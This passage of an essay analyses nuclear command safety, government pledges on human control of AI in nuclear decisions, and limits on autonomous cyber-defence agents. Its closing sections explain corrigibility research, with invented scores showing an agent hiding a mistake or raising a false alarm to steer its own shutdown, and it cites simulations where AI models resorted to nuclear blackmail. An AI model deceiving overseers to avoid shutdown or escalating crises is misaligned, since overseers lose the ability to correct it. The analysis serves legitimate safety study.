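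It also gives hardly any reason for leaving the crews' figure out of weapon reliability, saying only that the figure is currently required "to identify deficiencies and/or trends". Hayes shows why this matters with the example of a missile that works 90 per cent of the time and a crew that has an 85 per cent chance of receiving the order and acting on it. The chance that both go right is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, but a planner who looked only at the weapon's figure would expect 90 per cent.

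Hayes himself gives a better argument for keeping the two apart. In 1987 Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that the chance of getting a message through would keep changing during a nuclear attack, as aircraft flew out of range and generators ran out of fuel. Any single figure would rest on so many assumptions that it would mean very little. If so, multiplying by 0.85 would make the planners' estimate look more complete without making it much more accurate. Hayes objects to both the missing factor and false precision, and it is hard to fix one without making the other worse. Planners could at least state that their reliability figure for a weapon assumes the order has arrived.

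Peacetime success can also hide how little anyone understands the system. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months. He said he couldn't really explain why the system worked so well, because engineers had built it fifty years earlier with many different pathways.

### What a clean record can prove

Drills can't show that a catastrophe will never happen, so people have to infer it from the years without one. A simple calculation shows how weak that inference is.

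Suppose each weapon has a chance *p* of detonating by accident in any year. The chance of no detonation in *N* weapon-years is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 per cent when *pN* is about 3, so if *p* were greater than 3/*N*, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5 per cent. Statisticians call 3/*N* the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk, and this way of estimating it the rule of three.

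The American government has declassified its annual stockpile totals. They peaked at about 31,000 weapons in the late 1960s, and the totals from 1945 to 2023 add up to roughly 1 million weapon-years. The upper bound is therefore about 3 in a million per weapon per year.

The official limits use different units, so comparing the figures requires converting them. The table assumes a weapon lasts thirty years. Its last row uses a criterion from a late-1960s review, which covered a whole arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons.

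| Risk of an accidental nuclear detonation | Record without one | Highest risk that fits the record | Official limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon, over its lifetime | 1 million weapon-years | About 1 in 11,000 | 1 in a billion, in normal conditions |
| One accident | 32 accidents | About 9 per cent | 1 in a million |
| An arsenal of 10,000 weapons, in one year | 1 million weapon-years | About 3 per cent | 1 in a million |

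The risk could be about 90,000 times the official limit in the first two rows, and about 30,000 times in the third, and the clean record would still not be surprising. The true risk may be far below the limit, but the record isn't enough to confirm that.

The calculation is also generous, because it treats every weapon-year alike. A bomb locked in a bunker in 1995 is little evidence of how safe a bomb was on an airborne bomber in 1961. In several of the 32 accidents, all from the 1950s, the nuclear capsule wasn't in the bomb. Those accidents should hardly count, because they couldn't have caused a nuclear explosion.

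By the same rule, about 300 attempts in a row without a failure are enough to show that a radio link works at least 99 per cent of the time, and the Air Force can easily make that many. Showing that a weapon meets the limit of one in a million per accident would take 3 million accidents. An officer who wants more usable weapons can point to a score that has changed since last year, while an engineer who wants safer ones usually has only an argument about melting points and switches.

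### Was it luck or design?

When a false alarm ends harmlessly, it may mean that the safeguards work, or that we have been lucky so far. Sagan has called this "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase that Ford quotes.

Sagan leans towards crediting luck. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, he sees the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", which complex systems eventually produce however careful people are. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the system's design, so they learned less than they should have. He also thinks the same alarms could have ended much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

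There is good evidence for the part about learning. In 1958, less than three years before Goldsboro, a briefing officer told Eisenhower that the chance of a sealed weapon detonating by accident "approaches zero". NORAD said that its computers or communications sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these events before June 1980. On 28 May that year, two command centres briefly received false warnings of thousands of missiles. Officers apparently dismissed them as another random fault, although NORAD began a technical investigation. The warnings were the first sign of the fault that sent bomber crews running to their aircraft six days later.

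In the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers found that they couldn't predict when some weapons would become dangerous in an accident. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements were acceptable because no accidental detonation had occurred. The rule of three shows that the lack of a detonation was weak evidence for that decision. Sandia named four weapons that needed urgent attention, and in 1986 all four were still a concern.

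The reply is that safeguards come in layers, and that the last layer worked every time. Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts, but said there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", because people would check the data. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, uses the Senate's investigation to reject the claim that these alarms nearly led to war. Huessy is an advocate of land-based missiles, but the events support him on this point. On 3 June NORAD recognised the alarm as false within three minutes, and nobody prepared to fire anything. NORAD had also learned something, since it launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June.

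This reply works much better for the false alarms of 1980 than for Goldsboro. In 1980 people had several independent sensors and time to check them. At Goldsboro the last safeguard was a switch of a type known to move by accident, and nobody could intervene while the bomb was falling. Even for 1980, the reply holds only if officers would have been just as sceptical during a crisis. Podvig doubts this, because people who expect an attack at any moment will read an ambiguous screen differently.

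One kind of evidence that would help settle the matter is how far each failure got. If the layers work, most errors should stop at the first one and very few should reach the last. The false alarms partly fit this pattern. In 1979 and 1980 there were about 1,500 to 2,000 low-level conferences a year, and each year officers judged fewer than 100 of those events to be possible threats to North America. Blair says that only a handful ever became threat assessment conferences, and that by 1980 none had reached the level that brings in the president. But the alarm of 3 June went up a level after everyone had stopped believing it, so the level an alarm reached doesn't always show how convincing it was.

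The number of failures also has to be compared with the number of chances to fail. If the Goldsboro-type switches moved by accident thirty times in a few hundred rough landings and crashes, the first bomb was saved largely by luck, but if they did so in a million routine handlings, the switch was fairly good. A third test is whether the same fault comes back after people know about it, as it did on 6 June. Commanders could also measure how well crews catch errors by sending them false warnings without telling them it is a test, though doing this with live forces would create some of the danger it was meant to measure.

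Most of this evidence would have to come from the armed services. In 1959 the Sandia physicist Carl Carlson had to collect accident data from services that were reluctant to share it. He recommended that the Pentagon set up a channel to report every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission. More than fifty years later, the National Security Archive couldn't say when, or whether, the Pentagon had done so.

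## What are nuclear states doing about AI in nuclear command?

As far as outsiders can tell, no government lets a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. By the end of 2026 the United States, China, Britain and France had all promised, in different words, to keep people in control of that decision. Russia had resisted writing such a promise into an international text. But AI is moving into the work that comes before the decision, such as sorting sensor data and judging what an enemy intends, and most of the promises don't cover that work.

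### Where AI is entering the system

Computers have helped with early warning for decades. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the existing systems semi-automated because they help detect and track possible missile launches. The United States is modernizing its NC3, and Agahi thinks newer AI could process and verify the warning data better. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions.

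Evidence about other uses is thin. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams writes that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. She names no systems. She says many of these applications have already appeared in conventional wars, including those in Ukraine and Iran. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which retells a South China Morning Post article, lists American uses such as protecting nuclear facilities from cyberattack and modelling conflicts. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, though none of these uses would be surprising.

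| Where AI might enter | In use | Planned or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Semi-automated detection and tracking | Proposed: AI that verifies the data and presents it to officers |
| Intelligence | Support for analysts, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative | Proposed: estimates of an enemy's intentions in a crisis |
| Planning | Conflict models, logistics and targeting support, on weak evidence | No detailed public plans |
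| Communications security | Defence against cyberattack, on weak evidence | Proposed: AI that looks for weak points in a country's own command network |
| Advice to leaders | Decision support in conventional wars; nuclear use unconfirmed | Planned in general terms by Strategic Command |
| Launch decision | None that any government admits | Proposed in 2019: an automated American response |

The uses near the top of the table can still affect a nuclear launch. A failed logistics program may delay a convoy, but a warning program that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack could force a president to decide quickly whether to retaliate.

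Many researchers worry more about AI advising leaders. Pravda.Ru mentions research at King's College London in which advanced AI models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Nobody could die in the simulations, so the figure is poor evidence of what a president would do after hearing a model's advice. It is better evidence against assuming that a model will be cautious by default.

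### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France have nearly the same policy. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes their promise of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Britain's Ministry of Defence has also promised human *political* control, which would rule out leaving the decision to a duty officer.

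The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and assessments that leaders rely on. But each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that the United States and China would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They didn't define control, and neither country gave the other a way to verify compliance.

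A month later, in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that a message from the command authorities is genuine, and the principle that people must act deliberately to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This helps protect against a machine that launches without an order, but much less against one that gives the President bad advice, because the safeguards would not stop a genuine order based on that advice.

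Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", short for superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him saying that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency described Xi's position more vaguely, as a wish to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

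| Promise | Information and advice | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Where "critical" | Yes | Where "critical" |
| Britain and France | Where "critical" | Yes | Where "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Only the checks on messages | Assumes that the President decides | Yes |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Unclear | Humans "involved"; not specifically about nuclear weapons | No autonomy for major military actions |

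The 2026 understanding covers far more kinds of military action than the 2024 one, but human involvement in a decision is a weaker requirement than human control over it. An officer who watches a machine decide is arguably involved. Bessent was speaking in an interview, though, so his wording may not mean much.

### The United Nations votes and Russia's position

On 1 December 2025, in resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any parts that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other countries how they carry out those policies. The resolution isn't legally binding.

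The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it, but Pravda.Ru reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it. Pravda.Ru attributes this to vague wording that might restrict military development.

Britain and France thus voted against a resolution that cited their own policy. Their vote may still be consistent with that policy, since a government can accept human control of the launch decision and object to a demand covering every radio link and sensor. The American objection may have been more general. The United States also voted against a wider resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American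 delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology.

The subject came up again in spring 2026 at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries to forgoing nuclear weapons. Proposals for human control of nuclear command drew unusually broad support, including from Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the group of non-aligned countries. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia called the draft's reference to human control unnecessary and the drafters dropped it. The conference agreed on no final text, so the reference would not have taken effect anyway.

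Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question of human responsibility for nuclear use open as a bargaining chip. That may be true of Russia, but InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts. If so, the episode is weak evidence about the other states, which may have been content to let Russia take the blame or may have been willing to sign.

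Russia's published doctrine already reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to its president, but Russia refuses to accept human authority over that decision as an international obligation. It may want to keep something to trade, or to keep foreigners out of its command system. Either motive would explain its objection at least as well as a wish to protect Perimeter, since a system in which a crew has to approve the launch could probably pass as human control.

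This could still change. Pravda.Ru says that Russia, China and the United States discussed an agreement on human control in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met there, but the remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) are about nuclear war and nuclear arms in general. Two weeks later, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

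### How a person can approve a launch without really deciding

Imagine that a satellite detects heat from what might be missile launches. A program combines this with radar data and intelligence reports, and puts the chance of an attack at 96 per cent. Another program ranks the possible responses. The President sees the results with six minutes left and asks the officers on the line whether they agree. They have little else to go on, so they say yes, and he picks the top-ranked option.

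A person has made the decision, so Biden and Xi's promise has been kept. Yet the President couldn't find out why the program gave a figure of 96 per cent instead of 40, and had no time to get another opinion. Williams raises this problem by asking what meaningful human control could be if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the time for decisions so much that people need it to keep up.

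Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's conclusion without checking it. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command systems, found that relying too much on automated tools may weaken professional judgement. Officers who rarely practise reading the raw data will find it hard to overrule a program in six minutes.

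Combining sensors can also remove a safeguard. In June 1980, officers could see that satellite and radar data did not match the missile counts on their displays. A program that merges these sources into one number may hide such a mismatch, leaving officers with nothing independent to check that number against.

Computer advice affected nuclear readiness during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recount in *Out of the Loop* that the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. Its bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. VRYAN couldn't launch weapons, and people made every decision, but its estimates made officials' suspicions seem like objective findings.

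In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. A program that recognized false alarms sooner would give leaders more time, and one that missed fewer real attacks would strengthen positive control.

A warning system that produces fewer false alarms can still lead to more mistakes if officers trust it more. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old system produces ten serious false alarms a year and officers believe one in a thousand. They will be fooled about once a century. A new system produces only one a year, but officers have learned to trust it and believe one in fifty, so they will be fooled about once every fifty years. With a tenth as many false alarms, the new system is safer only if officers are less than ten times as likely to believe each one, and its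 designers can't find that out by testing the software alone.

### Proposals for testing human control

Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She doubts that reviewers can still assume any of this.

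Reviewers could also measure human control directly by planting false warnings in an exercise, showing the AI's assessment to only half the crews, and comparing how often each group catches the error. They should also find out what the system does if nobody responds in time. If it goes ahead unless a person objects, the person has a veto, which is a much weaker kind of control when communications fail.

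A country can carry out such reviews alone, without trusting its rival or showing anyone its software. It benefits even if the rival does nothing, because a mistaken launch would probably bring retaliation on its own cities. But nobody else learns whether the reviews were honest.

Other proposals need agreement between rivals. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes recommendations published in September 2026 by two participants in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit bans on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants a hotline for incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy.

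Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. The launch promises don't cover such attacks. If an autonomous program broke into a command network, the victim might take the intrusion for the start of a decapitation strike and have only minutes to decide how to respond. Neither government has officially endorsed these ideas.

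Verification is difficult because satellites can count silos but can't see what software is running. The experts cited by Pravda.Ru therefore suggest relying partly on hardware, by physically separating launch systems from networks that run analytical AI, with one-way links for data, and by using mechanical locks that need two people. An inspector might be able to confirm the separation without reading secret code. But these measures mostly protect the launch equipment, and false advice could still reach a president through the one-way link.

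### The case for an automated response

In 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued nearly the opposite, that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and other new weapons were reducing warning time, and Lowther and McGiffin feared that a first strike could cripple the command system before the President could respond. In their plan, people would choose the responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack and direct the forces accordingly.

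There are reasons to take their proposal seriously, even though it sounds strange. A president with a few minutes to choose from a list of prepared options doesn't deliberate much either, and rules that people wrote calmly might be better than a frightened person's judgement. A British prime minister's letter to submarine captains also decides the response in advance. An automated system might also deter a decapitation strike, which is one of the arguments for pre-delegation.

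In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that no one in the department supported AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI can strengthen nuclear stability, wrote in 2021, "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making."

Several of the objections are technical. There is almost no data from real nuclear wars to train an AI system on. The system might also make a mistake too quickly for anyone to stop it, as automated traders did in 2010 when they wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Unlike the stock market, a destroyed city would not recover. An enemy could also attack the software. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many players who had found a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system chose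 to exploit it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack.

The more basic problem is that short warning time matters mainly to a country that wants to launch under attack. A country with hidden submarines can wait, as long as an order eventually reaches them. Lowther and McGiffin are right to worry that no order would arrive, but sturdier communications and prepared successors address that risk without relying on a machine to recognize a nuclear war.

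### Are automated threats more believable?

Automation might also appeal to leaders because it could make their threats more credible. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel can win, because his opponent knows that he can't swerve. A leader who hands a nuclear threat to a machine might gain the same advantage, but would give up negative control.

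Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. At first the warning didn't mention nuclear weapons. In later versions Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike, either under ordinary human control or through an AI system that would launch automatically if it detected NATO's attack. Participants also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order.

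In the first two experiments, each person saw the vague warning and then one of the explicit threats. The members of Parliament saw all three versions, with the two explicit threats in random order. The first experiment included a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which the researchers later removed to make the test harder.

| Effect of the automated threat, compared with the human-controlled one | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
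|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked | About 12 percentage points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Opposition to NATO's attack | Higher; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | No statistically clear difference | 0.18 points higher on a seven-point scale |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

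Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, the share of participants who thought nuclear use was likely rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, and support for NATO's attack fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

Oddly, members of Parliament were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, even though they didn't find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their own estimates when a machine was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. Both explanations are possible, but 9 per cent of 117 politicians is only about ten people, so it would be unwise to rely much on this result.

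The scenario also gave automation a large advantage by having intelligence agencies confirm that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that to an enemy, who might suspect a hidden override. The experiments therefore show that automation could tempt a leader who wants to coerce others, but not that the temptation is strong. They also don't show how leaders would weigh it against the risk of an accident in their own arsenal.

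### Which controls have states kept?

States have most clearly kept the requirement that a human decide whether to launch. They give up fairly little by keeping it. Presidents and party leaders have strong reasons to want that power for themselves, and a human decision adds only minutes to the process. Governments that worry about losing those minutes, or about losing their leaders, already have submarines, designated successors or officers authorized in advance to launch. None of the four countries that made the promise is known to have dismantled a working system to keep it.

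If Lowther and McGiffin are right, the promise makes retaliation less certain, and the British experiments suggest that it may slightly reduce a government's bargaining power. These disadvantages could grow later if a rival automated its own forces and the government had to explain publicly why it was breaking its word.

States have been much less willing to accept controls that would reduce their speed or secrecy. Six nuclear-armed states voted against resolution 80/23, which demands oversight of the whole command system, and no government has publicly agreed to let a rival check its software. None of the promises sets a minimum time for a president to decide, or guarantees that officers can examine the sensor data without the AI's interpretation. The British, French and American promises do cover "informing" a decision, which could seriously limit those governments' use of AI if they interpreted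 it strictly.

This resembles the earlier trade in that leaders are keeping formal authority while the conditions for using it well may get worse. But pre-delegation deliberately gave up some control to make retaliation more certain, whereas AI in early warning might improve both control and the certainty of retaliation, if officers stay sceptical of its output. Governments may also be adopting AI mainly because it is useful and available, not because they particularly fear decapitation.

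Kennedy's locks on nuclear weapons were a more demanding commitment than any current promise about AI. They cost money, annoyed the armed services and could have stopped a loyal crew from firing. A comparable rule today would require officers to check two independent sensors without the AI's help before any warning reaches the President as a confirmed attack, even if the check takes most of the time available to launch under attack.

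## Does the nuclear precedent carry over to AI with built-in limits?

Nuclear history is a fairly good guide to how governments control the people who handle a dangerous system, but a much poorer guide to whether an AI system will stay within its limits. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point similarly argues that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its builders.

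### Three nuclear mechanisms and their AI counterparts

Suppose a state uses an AI agent to defend its army's supply network. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps without asking about each one. This one looks for intruders, and it can delete malicious code, block traffic and disconnect computers. Its operators work in another city, and one night it loses its connection to them.

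Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, argues that an agent like this has to be able to act alone because there are too few human experts and because hostile software could cut or fake the messages between a network and a distant monitoring centre. Kott's earlier paper, *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), adds that soldiers beside the equipment are unlikely to have the skill or the time to defend it.

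The army could restrain the agent in three ways that resemble nuclear arrangements.

| Nuclear mechanism | AI counterpart | In the supply network |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Some actions need authorisation from outside | The agent can't shut down a fuel depot without a code that headquarters holds |
| Pre-delegation | A standing mandate | If the agent can't reach its operators, it may disconnect infected computers but not enter foreign networks |
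| Perimeter | Wider autonomy that people switch on in a crisis | A general allows counter-attacks for 48 hours when war seems close |

Feaver and Geers were writing about human cyber commanders when they made the comparison with pre-delegation. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has called for a "permissive action link for AI". The comparison with Perimeter is an inference from how that system seems to have worked.

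To work like a PAL, the authorisation has to be outside the agent. The depot's control system could reject any shutdown command that came without the code. Only training the agent to leave the depot alone is closer to putting a rule in a missile crew's manual.

The Perimeter comparison is weaker than it looks because, on the best evidence, leaders switched that system on and duty officers then decided whether to fire. The general in the example acts only once, and then the agent decides for itself when to attack. A duty officer would often be too slow to make that decision. In a scenario from *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), hostile software gets into a friendly device within a tenth of a second. The defending agent requests help from its command node but gets no answer because the enemy is disrupting communications. After 28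 seconds, the agent quarantines or destroys the code of another friendly agent that the enemy has compromised.

### Stopping, continuing within limits, or continuing without them

A report from a NATO research group, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), considers what an agent should do if it can't reach an acceptable decision. The agent might do nothing, act with less confidence than usual, shut down, return home or destroy itself. The report concludes that no single answer suits every mission, so people have to choose one before they deploy the agent. A British prime minister makes a similar choice in advance when writing a letter of last resort.

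Kott describes the choice as a balance between the harm an agent might do to a friendly computer and the losses if it doesn't act. To take an invented example, suppose the agent loses contact with its operators 100 times a year, 90 times because of ordinary faults and 10 times because of attacks. Each attack does $20 million of damage if the agent stops, $5 million if it continues within fixed limits, and $2 million if it continues without limits. During an ordinary fault, an agent that keeps working sometimes mistakes healthy computers for infected ones, which costs an average of $100,000 per fault with limits and $200,000 without.

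An agent without limits might also make a grave error, such as disabling a foreign hospital or breaking into another country's nuclear command network. Suppose the chance of such an error is 1 in 1,000 each time the agent loses contact, and that each one costs $10 billion.

| When it loses contact, the agent | 90 faults | 10 attacks | Grave errors | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | $0 | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
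| Continues within fixed limits | $9 million | $50 million | $0 | $59 million |
| Continues without limits | $18 million | $20 million | $1,000 million | $1,038 million |

If grave errors are left out, the agent without limits costs the least. The limits are worth having only if the chance of a grave error each time contact is lost is above about 1 in 48,000, and if the agent keeps to them. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 143,000 losses of contact without a grave error to be fairly sure that the chance was lower than this. One agent would take more than 1,400 years to collect that record. A thousand copies could do it in about 17 months, but changing their software might make the old record worthless.

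War can change whether the limits are worth keeping. If the chance of a grave error is 1 in 10,000, the agent costs $59 million a year in peacetime with limits and $138 million without. If attacks do ten times as much damage in wartime, it costs $509 million with limits and $318 million without, so a government would have a good reason to remove them. But grave errors would probably cost more in wartime too, because a nuclear-armed enemy might mistake an intrusion for the start of a decapitation strike. If they also cost ten times as much, the agent without limits costs $1,218 million and the limits are worth keeping. Commanders see the damage from attacks every day but don't see a grave error until it happens, so they may well remove limits that they ought to keep.

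The enemy can also exploit the policy. If the agent stops whenever it loses contact, an attacker can disable it by cutting the link, just as a decapitation strike might disarm a country with strict central control. If the agent instead gains freedom to act then, an attacker might cut the link and disguise an attack so that the agent hits a third country.

To help with this, Feaver and Geers suggest letting cyber commanders block an attack even when nobody knows who is behind it, but requiring a positive identification before any significant retaliation. They would allow a counterstrike to damage the enemy's data or computers only if nothing else would stop a grievous attack. They think purely defensive authority may be enough, since defenders can stop most cyber attacks by finding and isolating the malicious code. However, they expect the rules to be looser than the nuclear ones, because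 attackers keep inventing methods nobody has planned for.

### Where the comparison with a warhead fails

A warhead does its peacetime job while unused, so a government can keep it locked for thirty years and lose very little, whereas the defence agent is useful only when it acts. Turning the agent off can also be unsafe. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask in *Corrigibility* what "shut down" should mean for an agent that is running heavy machinery on a building site. If it stops controlling the machines immediately, it may endanger people nearby, but if it has to dismantle what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. An agent that stopped halfway through rerouting a network's traffic might leave the network split in two.

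A nuclear detonation is also much easier to define than a breach of an agent's scope. The American safety rules could set a limit of one in a million because they also specified what yield counts as a detonation. In the 28-second scenario, each agent's task is to defend the device it runs on, but it ends up attacking software on someone else's device. Its designers present this as good defence, while a lawyer might call it a breach. Until a government settles cases like this, it can't set a limit on how often breaches may happen or measure how often they do.

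AI is easier to study than nuclear weapons in one respect, because engineers can count an agent's minor breaches every week, whereas the nuclear laboratories had to learn from a few dozen serious accidents. Feaver and Geers point out a similar difference between nuclear war and cyberattacks. The American military prepared for nuclear war without fighting one after 1945, while somebody is attacking American networks almost all the time.

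AI models can be copied, which creates a problem that guards and fences don't solve. Someone who steals a locked warhead has only one, and its owner will notice that it has gone. The owner of a copied AI model may not notice the theft, because the original is still in place. Klyman and Piliero write that people can then cheaply remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data of their choice. An officer could do the same to his own side's agent. In the early 1970s a Secretary of Defense could have discovered the Minuteman zeros by reading a checklist, but checking AI agents would mean repeatedly comparing the software at every site with the approved version. But a government could send an improved limit to all its agents in a day, whereas Kennedy's locks took about fourteen years to reach all the weapons they were meant for.

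Rivals would find it hard to see what limits an agent has. The Modern War Institute notes that British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and it doubts that anything similar will reveal when a rival has built a superintelligent AI. The removal of an AI's limits would probably be hard to detect too, so a state that suspects its rival of removing them can't easily check, and may remove the limits on its own AI as a precaution.

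The most important difference is that an AI agent can have goals. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, lists ten reasons why AI is harder to manage than nuclear weapons, including that nuclear weapons don't make their own plans. A PAL has to stop unauthorized people from arming a bomb, but a lock on an AI agent may also have to stop the agent itself from getting around it.

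### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

An agent can't pursue its goal once it is off, so it may have a reason to resist. Soares and colleagues study a simple version of this problem. Their agent chooses the action with the highest expected score. It gets one score for doing its job and another for shutting down after someone presses a button. They wanted an agent that meets five conditions:

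1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent this.
3. It has no reason to cause it.
4. It builds other programs only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it does its job as well as it can.

The second and third conditions are in tension, as an invented example shows. The defence agent gets 10 points for continuing its work, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its operators will press the button. It can cut this chance to 10 per cent by hiding a mistake, or increase it to 90 per cent by raising a false alarm. Either trick lowers its score for working by 1 point.

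| Points for shutting down | Leave the operators alone | Hide a mistake | Raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the agent's score for shutting down is too low, it does best by deceiving its operators so that it can continue, and if the score is too high, it does best by frightening them into pressing the shutdown button. It leaves them alone only when the scores for shutting down and continuing are close to equal.

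Engineers could try to keep the scores equal by compensating the agent for whatever it loses when it shuts down. Soares and colleagues show that this meets the first condition but leaves the agent with nothing to gain from making sure that shutdown works properly. If the agent writes a small program to scan computers, it will leave out the off switch if doing so makes the program slightly faster.

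The agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead to strange behaviour. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, and since the agent ignores cases where the button is pressed, it calculates an expected score of 10. A more capable agent might arrange its own shutdown whenever its work was going badly, perhaps by doing something destructive.

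In 2015 no proposal met all five conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that maximises a single total reward can't meet them in every situation of a broad class, including ones where it can tamper with its own reward. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argues that they can be prevented from manipulating people into doing it. This seems a poor fit for a defence agent, since an enemy could disarm the network by offering the agent an easier way to get shut down.

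### An agent that is unsure what its operators want

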